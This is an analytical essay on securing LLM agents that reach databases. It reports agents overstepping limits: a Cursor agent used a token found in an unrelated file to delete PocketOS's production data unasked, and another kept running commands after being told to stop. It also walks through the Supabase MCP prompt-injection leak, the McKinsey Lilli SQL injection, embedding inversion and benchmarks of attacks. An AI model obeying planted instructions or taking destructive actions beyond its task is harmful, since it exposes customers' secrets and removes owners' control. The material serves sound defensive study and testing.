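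The demonstration attacked a test database hosted by Supabase, a company that runs PostgreSQL databases for other people's applications. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that nobody had reported a leak of customer data through the company's MCP server.

### From a ticket to a leak

The test database imitated a customer support system. It had tables for tickets, the messages in them and integration tokens, according to Tansive, an open-source project whose developer later built a defence against the attack. Integration tokens are secret keys that let an application use other services.

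The attacker wrote a message in a support ticket, as any customer could, instructing the coding agent to read the table of tokens and add its contents to the ticket. The application saved the message as a database row. Later, a developer using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asked for the latest tickets. The agent fetched them through Supabase's MCP server, so the attacker's message entered the agent's prompt. The agent then ran one query to read the tokens and another to insert them as a new message, which the attacker could see by opening the ticket.

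Willison (2025) points out in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that Supabase's server met all three conditions of the lethal trifecta by itself, whereas most attacks of this kind depend on a user combining several MCP servers.

### Whose permissions did the agent use?

The test database had row-level security, which PostgreSQL applies according to the role a program connects under. But Cursor's agent connected under Supabase's service role, which is exempt from it. Some ordinary jobs need this exemption, such as a nightly job that adds up every customer's orders.

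| Step | Who chose it | Whose permissions applied |
|---|---|---|
| Write a message in the ticket | The attacker | The attacker's |
| List the latest tickets | The developer | The service role's |
| Read the tokens | The attacker, through the message | The service role's |
| Copy the tokens into the ticket | The attacker, through the message | The service role's |
| Open the ticket | The attacker | The attacker's |

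The database couldn't distinguish the developer's request from the attacker's, because both came from the same agent under the same role. In the last step, row-level security worked as intended but didn't protect the tokens, because they were now in a message on the attacker's own ticket, which he was entitled to read.

Supabase disputes that MCP bypasses row-level security. It says the rules remain fully enforced and that the server was operating with higher privileges in this case. That is accurate, but it makes no difference to the owner of the tokens, because the rules didn't apply to the role the agent was using.

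If the agent's role had given it access to only the two support tables, the database would have rejected the query for the tokens. But tickets are private too, and an agent that can read and write to all of them could still copy one customer's address into another customer's ticket.

### What Supabase changed

In July 2025 a Supabase engineer described the first changes on Hacker News. Supabase had revised its documentation to encourage read-only access, and its server now wrapped query results in text that discouraged the model from following commands inside them. The published attacks then stopped working, even on weaker models such as Claude Haiku 3.5. The engineer still called prompt injection "generally an unsolved problem", and complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered the company's messages.

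In its September post, Supabase conceded that these guardrails had reduced the risk without eliminating it, and advised developers never to connect an agent directly to production data, meaning the live records of real customers. The post's author had at first wanted to dispute General Analysis's test setup but concluded that it was realistic, since many people who have a model write their application's code have no separate test database.

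The table combines the protections in the post with those in Supabase's later documentation.

| Protection | Effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Queries run as a database user that can't write, and the server's other tools for making changes are off | The agent can still read private data and send it out another way |
| Project scoping | The server reaches only one project | Tickets and tokens may be in the same project |
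| Tool groups | The developer can switch off tools the agent doesn't need | Listing tickets requires the same query tool as reading tokens |
| Wrapped results | A warning surrounds the returned data | The model may follow the planted instruction anyway |
| Manual approval | The user approves each tool call | A tired user approves without reading, or part of the call is off screen |

Read-only mode would have stopped the demonstration, because the agent sent the tokens out by writing to the database. An agent that can also open web pages could still leak the tokens by putting them into a web address, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. A coding agent may also be able to send email or publish files. The developer therefore has to check every tool in the session, including those unrelated to Supabase.

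Read-only mode and project scoping also have to be turned on. Supabase's instructions on GitHub recommend both, and its setup pages fill them in. But a developer who enters only the server's address gets neither, and the agent can then reach every project in the organization.

More recently, Supabase added a confirmation step for destructive SQL. It describes the step as "a guardrail, not a guarantee" of human review, because some applications answer the confirmation request automatically. The step might also miss an attack that copies tokens into a ticket, because copying destroys no data.

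Keeping the agent away from production data is the strongest of these measures, because a thief gains nothing from invented records. But it also rules out some of the work a developer would want an agent to do. If customer 7's refund failed because of something odd in her order, the fault may not appear in a test database. An anonymized copy might preserve it, but customers also type names and addresses into their messages, and a program that blanks out the name column won't remove those.

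### Why there may be no complete fix

SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may not decline in the same way, because language models have no equivalent of the parameterized query. Detecting attacks, training a model to rank instructions and marking outside text are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks.

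This argument is about present models and doesn't prove anything about all possible ones. Some Hacker News commenters thought telephone networks had already shown the solution. The networks once carried control signals on the same line as speech, so callers could whistle the control tones, and the networks fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Another commenter replied that such a separation holds only while the part that reads the content is too simple to act on its meaning. I think the reply is right about agents, since people want them to read a ticket and work out from the text what needs doing.

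If a model can always be fooled, the developer has to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can. David C passes on a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. With several authors, only the permissions they all share would remain:

permissions after reading = agent's ∩ author 1's ∩ author 2's ∩ …

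Suppose the shop's agent reads a ticket from customer 7. It can then read her orders and reply to her, but it can't read the tokens, because she can't. If it also reads a ticket from customer 8, it loses access to both customers' orders, since neither customer is allowed to see the other's. This rule would have prevented the leak, but after a developer asked for the 20 latest tickets, the agent could have done little more than read the public help pages for the rest of the session.

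David C also advises logging tool calls and watching for failures, because an attacker usually needs several attempts. If an agent was asked to list tickets and the database refused its request for tokens, that would be an obvious warning. The service role's unrestricted access also removes this warning, because the database refuses it almost nothing.

### Designs that keep outside text from choosing actions

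*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar rule: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action that could do harm. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | It can't do anything the developer didn't foresee |
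| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside text | It can't add a step after seeing a result |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | The task has to divide up this way |
| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | The first model has to handle text it can't see |
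| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program before any outside text arrives | The program has to provide for every case in advance |
| Context minimization | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The reply can't draw on details in the message |

The last design protects against a malicious user but not against a planted ticket. With a fixed plan, an attacker can't add actions but may still alter the content of the planned ones. If the plan is to summarize a ticket and email the summary to a manager, the ticket can determine the contents of the email.

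One of the paper's case studies is an agent that answers questions from SQL databases and writes Python code to analyse the results. In the safer version, the model writes the SQL and the Python, and ordinary software runs both without showing the model any rows, so instructions planted in the database can't influence it. But the model also can't check whether the results answer the question. If it searches for orders from "March" and the table stores months as numbers, the query returns nothing, and the model can't correct the query because it doesn't see the empty result.

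Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would also run the Python in a sandbox. This doesn't reduce usefulness, but private data can still appear in a chart or an answer. They consider it impractical to ask the user to approve every data transfer, because the number of requests grows with every question and every repeated query.

With a fixed plan, the developer in the demonstration could still have seen the latest tickets. Listing them takes one query, and software can display the rows without a model reading them. The attacker's message would have appeared on the screen as a strange complaint, and no model would have acted on it.

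Finding the tickets that mention late coats requires a model to read them, but map-reduce can handle this. A separate copy of the model reads each ticket and returns yes or no, so a malicious ticket can at most cause its own misclassification. A request to read a customer's bug report and fix the fault is harder, because the report has to influence what the agent does next, and these designs are meant to prevent that.

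### Tracking where each result came from

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) criticizes such designs for restricting agents to queries that a developer has predicted. It proposes data-flow control, in which the agent can write any query and the database controls which data may flow into the result. Access rules determine who may read a row, whereas data-flow rules can also limit how rows are combined and where they go.

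Their rule against prompt injection gives every table a column that records whether a row is sanitized. Text written by users or agents starts as unsanitized, and a check, such as a review by a person or a search for suspicious patterns, can change that. The database then returns an output row only if every input row that contributed to it is sanitized:

keep output o only if sanitized(i) is true for every input row i that contributed to o

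Suppose the shop has three tickets, and the third contains the attacker's message:

| Ticket | Sanitized |
|---|---|
| 1. The coat came late | Yes |
| 2. The coat is too small | Yes |
| 3. The attacker's message | No |

If the agent lists the tickets, it gets the first two, but if it asks how many there are, it gets nothing, because all three rows contributed to the count. Here the rule blocks a harmless answer, since the number 3 couldn't have carried an instruction. The rule also hides every new ticket until something has checked it, although new tickets are the ones support staff most need. If the check is an automatic filter, any malicious ticket that the filter misses can still reach the agent.

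The method changes a query before the database runs it, like the query rewriting that limits a customer to her own orders. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) reports that recording the full origin of every result can slow a query by anywhere from 20% to a factor of 10,000. The rewritten queries compute only what the rule needs, and they added about 0% to running times across five database systems. The method doesn't yet cover queries that involve negation, such as one that lists customers who have never ordered.

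A more serious limit is that the rules apply to one query at a time. In the demonstration, the agent read the tokens with one query, then used another to insert them into a ticket as literal text. A rule against moving tokens into tickets would have missed this, because nothing in the second query connected the text to the table of tokens.

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to an agent's tool calls. Software outside the model saves the user's request and every tool's inputs and outputs as database tables, then checks each proposed action against rules before it runs. In one test, a user asks the agent to buy another of a shirt he already owns, and an email contains an instruction to buy something else. The rule requires the product to come from the user's order history. When the agent breaks it, the software reports the failed rule and the allowed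 tables. The agent then has to write the action as a query that takes the product from one of those tables, so the software can trace where it came from.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, coding and everyday tasks, an agent built on the open model Qwen3 235B completed 61% of its tasks with this protection, and the ASR was 0%. Six of the nine existing defences in the comparison also had low attack rates but completed few tasks, among them CaMeL, a code-then-execute system that Supabase recommends. The explanations made much of the difference:

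| Response to a broken rule | Change in tasks completed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent | −36.2 |
| Say only that it broke a security rule | −10.5 |
| Explain the rule and the permitted sources | +6.5 |

All three responses reduced the attack success rate to about zero, so simply blocking forbidden actions prevents nearly all the attacks, but it leaves some work unfinished.

These results come from one fixed style of attack, and nobody tried to design an attack against the rules. Some of AgentDyn's planted instructions were in documents that the agent needed for its task. For those, the researchers relied on a language model to spot the instruction, and it can be fooled like any other filter. Each task also needed its own rules. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of them from examples, and the researchers acknowledge that some may be too strict or too loose. On another benchmark,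 overly strict rules stopped one model from taking safe actions. In the shop, where employees ask for something different every day, someone would have to write or check a rule for each new kind of request before the agent could act on it.

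## Two database failures that did not deceive the model: PocketOS and McKinsey's Lilli

In the Supabase demonstration, an attacker wrote a message to mislead the agent. A company can also lose its data, or control of its assistant, when nobody tries to mislead the model. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database while working on another task. A month earlier, a security company reported that it had broken into the database behind an assistant at the consulting firm McKinsey by attacking the software around the model.

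### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Most of the known details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

The deletion happened on 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. A Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

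To do this, the agent needed an API token, a secret key for sending commands to Railway. It searched for one and found it in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any command. The agent sent one request, and in nine seconds Railway deleted the production volume and the backups stored on it.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

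Reports differ on the cause. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes an agent that had access to Railway for a routine optimization and misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Crane's post mentions no such command. Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane that nobody told the agent to delete a database. Crane's version therefore seems more likely, although Railway may have taken that detail from him.

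The accounts also differ on how much data was recovered. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data". Techzine, a technology news site, reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the most recent months. That matches Crane's first post, so it may describe the situation before Railway found the missing data.

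### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it hadn't read Railway's documentation, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane presents this reply as the agent's admission, "on the record, in writing".

The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The model generated it after the deletion, from a prompt that would have included its rules, its earlier commands and a request to explain them. An apology listing the broken rules is a likely continuation of such a prompt, whatever led to the deletion. A session log could show that the agent never opened Railway's documentation, but not that it "guessed". Any reasoning the model wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, though still not conclusive.

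The reply does quote one of the written rules, which was against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, but the agent deleted the volume with a web request to Railway, so the rule as quoted didn't literally cover the deletion. A careful employee would have understood the rule's purpose, but no list of forbidden commands can include every dangerous one.

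A broader rule in the prompt, such as one against ever deleting production data, might have failed too. The agent's reply suggests that it took the volume for a staging volume, so it could have sent the same request without seeing any conflict with the rule. A rule in a prompt works only if the model recognizes the situation the rule describes and then follows the rule. Crane reports an earlier case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. He concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, are "advisory, not enforcing".

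### Controls that don't depend on the agent

A token with less access is the most obvious missing control. Crane complains that every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but he concedes that the setup process made the broadest one the easiest to create. Crane needed a limit on what a token could do, and these only limit where it works. To manage the domains of his live service, he would presumably have needed a production token, which might still have been able to delete the production volume. The only option Abdelwahab describes as having detailed permissions is for outside applications acting on a user's behalf.

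PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but the token worked in both. To separate them properly, a developer has to keep every credential that production accepts off the computer where the agent works. If the agent then picks the wrong volume, Railway rejects the request and the developer sees an error message.

The deletion didn't require confirmation either. Crane suggests requiring the user to type the volume's name or to approve the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would slow down a person, but an agent that can write the deletion request can also write the name. Approval by text message or email works only if the agent can't give the approval itself.

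Railway chose a delay instead. Its dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them immediately. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer called sungkhum asked about this and learned that the API now keeps them for 48 hours too. That delay would probably have saved PocketOS a weekend's work, because Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But it covers only the deletion of whole volumes. If an agent uses SQL to delete every row, the volume stays in place and the owner needs a backup to recover the data.

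How much a backup saves depends on its age. If the online shop takes 40 orders a day and backs up its database every night, it can lose at most about 40 orders. With a backup that is 90 days old, it loses

40 × 90 = 3,600 orders

A recent backup doesn't help if the token that can delete the data can also delete the backup. Crane points out that Railway kept volume backups on the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping the volume would delete them. Railway also keeps disaster-recovery copies elsewhere, which may have made the recovery possible. But Crane apparently couldn't restore them himself, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

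Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the agent at PocketOS sent its request directly to Railway's API, and any agent that can run commands on a developer's computer could do the same with a token it finds there.

Other agents have destroyed live data too. A blog post by Prisma, which makes database software, says that a coding agent wiped a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. This was the Replit incident of July 2025. A year later, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped all 22 tables of a personal website's Supabase database, the Russian site SecurityLab reported. The agent had run a Prisma command that compares versions of a database's structure.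 The command uses a temporary database, which it empties first, but the agent had given it the live one instead. A filter that looked for words such as "delete" could easily have let the command through.

These cases show that the problem has occurred with different tools and a newer model. We can't tell from them how often it occurs, because developers rarely post about sessions in which an agent doesn't delete anything.

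### Breaking into Lilli without talking to the model

Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't protect a database from an intruder who reaches it another way. McKinsey's assistant, Lilli, uses RAG to answer questions from the firm's own research, and more than 43,000 employees can use it. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, attacked Lilli with its own AI agent, starting with no password. CodeWall published its account, *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, on 9 March.

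According to CodeWall, its agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepted requests. Twenty-two didn't require a login, and one of these saved users' searches to the database. Lilli's developers had protected the text of each search with a parameterized query, but their software copied the names of the request's fields directly into the SQL command, which allowed SQL injection.

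In the shop's software, such a request might have a field called "search" containing "coat returns". A placeholder can hold "coat returns" but not a column name. Michael D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, notes that column names therefore need separate protection. The usual method is to accept only names on a fixed list. D'Angelo is a co-founder of Promptfoo, which also sells AI testing.

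CodeWall's agent used the database's error messages to refine its requests, and CodeWall claims the agent had full read and write access within two hours. CodeWall says the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million document passages. It also found 95 configurations for Lilli's models, including system prompts, which CodeWall says were in the database the agent could write to.

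### Changing the answers without changing the code

Many applications store the system prompt as a row in a database table, so that staff can edit it without releasing new software. The application includes this row in the prompt for every question, so if an intruder changes it, the assistant follows the new instructions from the next question onward. Developers who checked the application's code would not find the change, because the code stays the same.

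Write access to other tables would give an intruder more ways to change an answer:

| What the intruder edits | What could happen next |
|---|---|
| The system prompt | The model follows the intruder's instructions in every conversation |
| The text of a passage | The model repeats a false claim from what looks like a genuine document |
| The search settings | The retriever returns different documents |
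| The access rules | An employee's answer contains records that the employee may not see |

Editing a passage is easier than planting one, because a planted passage first has to outscore the genuine ones. An intruder can change "30 days" to "90 days" in the shop's return policy record and leave the embedding alone, so the passage ranks exactly as before. The record still names the policy team as the author, and the intruder may also be able to alter the upload date and the list of changes. Provenance protects against this only if the shop keeps it where the intruder can't edit it.

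It is unclear whether an intruder could have edited Lilli's passages. CodeWall says its agent could have rewritten the prompts, but it describes the passages only as readable. It also lists them among the things it found beyond the SQL injection.

Least privilege would have reduced the danger. An endpoint that saves searches needs permission only to add rows to one table, not to read passages or change prompts. D'Angelo recommends treating prompts and retrieval rules as controlled configuration instead of ordinary editable rows. The shop could keep its prompts with its code, where a second developer reviews each change, and prevent the application from starting with an unapproved prompt.

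### What CodeWall demonstrated

McKinsey fixed the flaws within a day of learning about them. A spokesperson said an outside firm had investigated and found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorized party accessed client data or confidential client information, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*.

McKinsey's statement seems to contradict CodeWall's account, but the two may be compatible. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), Edward Kiledjian, a security analyst who took no part in the test, distinguishes between the data an intruder could reach, the data it opened, and the data it took away. CodeWall emphasizes what its agent could reach, while McKinsey's statement is about what somebody accessed. The statement covers only client data, so it doesn't rule out CodeWall's report that its agent retrieved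 at least one real employee identifier.

Kiledjian considers the vulnerability credible, partly because McKinsey acknowledged and fixed it, but he thinks CodeWall overstated what it had proved. CodeWall published no screenshots or other technical proof of its totals, which might be counts of rows that the agent never read. He also doubts the two-hour claim, because extracting data through this kind of injection is usually slow. CodeWall also claimed that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", but a database that records every edit would log the change.

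CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the break-in sound as serious as possible, since its post ends by inviting companies to buy such tests. It says it tested only as much as it needed to confirm each flaw, and it doesn't claim to have changed a prompt. Its warning that write access could be used to alter the advice consultants receive is plausible, but it didn't demonstrate this. Kiledjian also questions whether McKinsey's public policy on reporting security flaws authorized anyone to explore a live database.

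### What a stolen index reveals

An intruder who copies a document store usually gets the passages as ordinary text, because the application has to give the model text to read. According to CodeWall, Lilli's store held passages in this form, along with the locations of the original files. Some developers keep the text elsewhere and store only embeddings, which are lists of numbers, in the searchable index. An attacker can sometimes recover the text from the embeddings, a technique called embedding inversion.

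Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed this with a method called Vec2Text. Let v be a stolen embedding and E_P the encoder that produced it. The attacker looks for the text x̂ whose embedding is closest to v:

x̂ = argmax_x cos(E_P(x), v)

Vec2Text starts with a guess and improves it, because nobody could try every possible text. A trained model proposes a text from the embedding v, the encoder turns this text into an embedding, and the model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct its proposal. Vec2Text then repeats the process. Countless sentences would share one of the shop's two-number embeddings, but a real embedding has hundreds of numbers, so far fewer short texts fit it.

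Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 tokens long, or roughly two dozen words, but it needed repeated corrections to do so. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reran the experiments and compared its results with the originals. In both studies, a single correction exactly recovered at most about 5% of texts.

More recent recovery rates on commercial encoders are lower but still high enough to matter. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted Vec2Text to two of these encoders, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, slightly longer than the one-sentence passages in the shop's store. For the OpenAI encoder, the attack exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitals and spaces. Elaasar and Lopes caution that these rates describe one version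 of the attack on particular datasets and don't measure how often it recovers sensitive details.

Exact match is a strict test because a reconstruction with one wrong word counts as a failure, even though it may still contain a patient's diagnosis. But a typical 100-word passage is several times longer than the texts in these experiments. Morris and colleagues left longer texts to future work, so their results don't show that an attacker could recover a whole handbook at these rates.

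Besides the stolen embeddings, every published method reviewed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) requires the attacker to have either access to the encoder or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Access is easy to get when the encoder is a commercial product that anyone can pay to use. One recent method, Zero2Text, doesn't require the attacker to train a model. It has an existing language model propose sentences and uses the encoder's output to choose among them.

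Some defences change the stored numbers. One multiplies every embedding by a secret factor, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling each embedding to length one. If the shop multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 5, it stores (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives back the original:

(3, 4) ÷ 5 = (0.6, 0.8)

Adding random noise is harder to reverse, but enough noise to hide the text can also make the retriever return the wrong passages. Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the text they came from. For the shop, this means restricting who can read the index, even if it contains no text, and deleting a customer's embeddings when deleting her messages.

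## How connected systems are tested

CodeWall found the vulnerabilities in Lilli by attacking the live system, and PocketOS learned what its token could do when it lost its data. A company can find such faults earlier by attacking a copy of its system.

### A test plan for the shop's assistant

Suppose the shop's assistant answers questions from a policy library and can read and change the order database. To test it, the shop makes a disposable copy of the library and the database, fills the copy with invented customers, redirects outgoing email to a file and restores the copy after every test. The copy also needs credentials that the live system rejects, to avoid a repeat of what happened at PocketOS.

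The tests within each set differ in only one respect, so a change in the result has one likely cause. In one set, testers ask the model how long a customer has to return a coat, using four versions of the library. The copy gives the return period as 37 days because a model could guess 30, a common return period.

| Library | Pages on returns | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The current page (37 days) | 37 days |
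| False | The current page and a forged one (90 days) | 37 days |
| Expired | Only the old page (14 days), marked with its end date | It can't find a current policy |
| Missing | None | It doesn't know |

If the assistant still answers "37 days" when the page is missing, the text is still stored somewhere, perhaps in a cache. Testers should also ask each question several times, since a model can answer differently each time.

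To test permissions, the shop sends the same request under two roles. An accountant who asks for the total of March's orders should get £250, and a warehouse worker should get a refusal. If the shop tested only the warehouse worker, an assistant that refused everyone would pass. An assistant also fails if it answers a different, permitted question without saying so, which GPT-5-mini often did in the tests by Fei and colleagues.

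Testers can detect leaks by adding marker records to the database. These are harmless invented entries with text that occurs nowhere else, such as a customer who lives at 9041 Quillfeather Lane. Software searches for that text in every answer, and also in tool calls, image URLs and outgoing requests, because in EchoLeak the data left inside a URL. If each table has its own marker, testers can tell which table leaked. An exact search misses a marker that the model has translated or encoded, so testers should also check whether the database returned the marker record to the model.

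To test requests that change data, software compares the whole database before and after each request. When an employee asks the assistant to refund order 102, that refund should be the only change. Testers then repeat the request with a customer message stored in the database telling the assistant to refund order 104 too. They shouldn't rely on the assistant's report of what it changed.

### Measuring each stage

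A forged page can fail because the retriever doesn't return it or because the model disregards it. A hidden instruction can also fail later, when the model attempts an action and other software blocks it. A single ASR combines these stages, so the testers record each one:

P(wrong answer) = P(retrieved) × P(wrong answer | retrieved)

P(action) = P(retrieved) × P(attempt | retrieved) × P(action | attempt)

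The vertical bar means "given that". To estimate P(wrong answer | retrieved), testers look only at the tests in which the planted page reached the prompt and calculate the fraction that ended in the attacker's answer. Actions need a separate formula because an assistant can answer correctly while carrying out a hidden instruction.

Suppose the shop tries two assistants on 200 questions each, with a forged page for every question:

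| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Forged page reached the prompt | 20 of 200 (10%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Assistant repeated the false claim | 18 | 24 |
| Overall ASR | 18 ÷ 200 = 9% | 24 ÷ 200 = 12% |
| ASR once the page reached the prompt | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% | 24 ÷ 160 = 15% |

A has the lower overall rate only because its retriever happened to miss most of the forgeries. Its model repeats nearly every forgery it is given. A forger who copied the customer's question into the page, as in PoisonedRAG, could get that page retrieved almost every time, and A's overall rate would then approach 90%.

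A milder version of this appears in Korn's results for an ordinary false passage. The passage succeeded against his agent on 11.4% of all questions and against his recursive system on 18.7%. Among questions where the passage reached the system, the rates were almost equal, at 17.1% and 18.9%.

The formula for wrong answers also assumes that the planted page caused them. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, checked this with a small Llama model. On 17 of 100 HotpotQA questions, the reply contained the attacker's answer before they planted anything. After they planted one passage per question, the attacker's answer appeared on 46 questions where it had not appeared before. When they removed the planted passages and reran those 46 questions, it disappeared from 45.

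### Attacks that a defence prevents or introduces

Dahal and Xiong also saved four answers to each question, from clean and poisoned retrieval, with a defence off and on. They could then calculate

net reduction = share of attacks prevented − share introduced

where an introduced attack is a question on which only the defended system gives the attacker's answer. In one test, their adaptation of TrustRAG prevented 20 attacks and introduced 20, so the total stayed at 60 out of 100. A study that counted only the prevented attacks would have reported a success.

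But the researchers made this count by searching the replies for the attacker's answer. When they read the 40 replies, they found that 16 of the 20 preventions were genuine but only six of the 20 introductions were. In the other 14, the defended system had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence. When a language model judged the replies, the number endorsing the false answer also fell with the defense, from 35 to 11.

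By contrast, adding a warning about unreliable evidence to the prompt made results worse on both measures, raising the judged rate from 35% to 61%. The samples were small and the defences were adapted versions, so these results are more useful for deciding how to test than for choosing a product.

### RAG Security Bench

Results are hard to compare when researchers test attacks on different questions. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAG Security Bench, which runs 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions. Some attacks are designed to produce a particular wrong answer, and others to make the system refuse to answer, either on chosen questions or whenever a trigger word appears. Each category of attack has 100 target questions, and the default system gives GPT-4o-mini the top five passages.

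The benchmark uses five standard question sets and two enlarged versions of each, with more passages that contain the right answer. The enlarged sets made a large difference to the ASR:

| Question set | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 88% |
| Medium enlargement | 11% | 50% |
| Large enlargement | 3% | 20% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 96% |
| Medium enlargement | 30% | 66% |
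| Large enlargement | 8% | 44% |

For most of the original Natural Questions targets, only one of the five retrieved passages contained the right answer. The shop's library likewise states the return period on one page. Repeating it on ten pages would make a forgery less likely to succeed, but the shop would have to correct all ten whenever the policy changed.

The next table shows how the defences performed on the original Natural Questions set. The last column covers an attack called Phantom. The undefended system never retrieved Phantom's planted passages, so this column roughly indicates how much each defence reduces performance when no attack is working.

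| Defence | PoisonedRAG, ASR | CorruptRAG, ASR | Correct answers under Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 83% | 69% |
| InstructRAG (the model reasons about which passages to trust) | 57% | 62% | 98% |
| RobustRAG (keyword vote) | 31% | 26% | 84% |
| AstuteRAG (compares passages with the model's own knowledge) | 58% | 69% | 95% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 96% |
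| Filter on embedding length | 61% | 89% | 96% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 82% |

TrustRAG stopped nearly all the attacks here but seems to have lowered accuracy by about 17 points. Rewording the question as a defence raised the attack success rate under Phantom from 0% to 30%. Phantom counts a refusal as a successful attack, and the rewording itself probably caused many of the refusals.

In tests of whether an attack can produce false answers, refusals lower the attack success rate. Dahal and Xiong tried to check whether the TrustRAG defence still allowed correct answers to clean questions, but their judge's results were inconclusive for 147 of 200 HotpotQA replies. They therefore left open whether the defence preserves useful answers.

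### AgentDojo

RAG Security Bench mostly tests answers. For actions, researchers often use a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*. An agent works in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency or bank, where emails, web pages and files may contain planted instructions. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting:

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases

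AgentDojo measures how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. Code judges each case by checking the final state of the test environment, for example whether the agent transferred money. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an instruction that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

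In 2024 tests, an attack disguised as an important message from the user worked on GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases. When the message addressed GPT-4o as Claude, the rate fell to 23.7%. A tester who reuses an attack written for another model could therefore underestimate the risk by about half.

The best defence had the agent choose its tools before it read any outside text, which reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. For example, an agent that has selected only a tool for reading email can't send email. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

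More capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed to complete the attacker's task even when they tried. Testers can detect this by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request. If the agent still fails, the attack may have failed only because the agent couldn't do the task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo includes this check, and describes a version of AgentDojo with over 900 combinations of tasks.

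The position of an instruction can matter as much as its wording. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put the same text either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the agent what the tool does. For Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate was 8.8% in the output and 74.6% in the description. For GPT-4.1, it was 54.9% in the output and 6.8% in the description. Across 13 models, the safer model in one position was the weaker one in the other for 35 of the 78 possible pairs. If the shop connects its assistant to other companies' MCP servers, it should test both positions.

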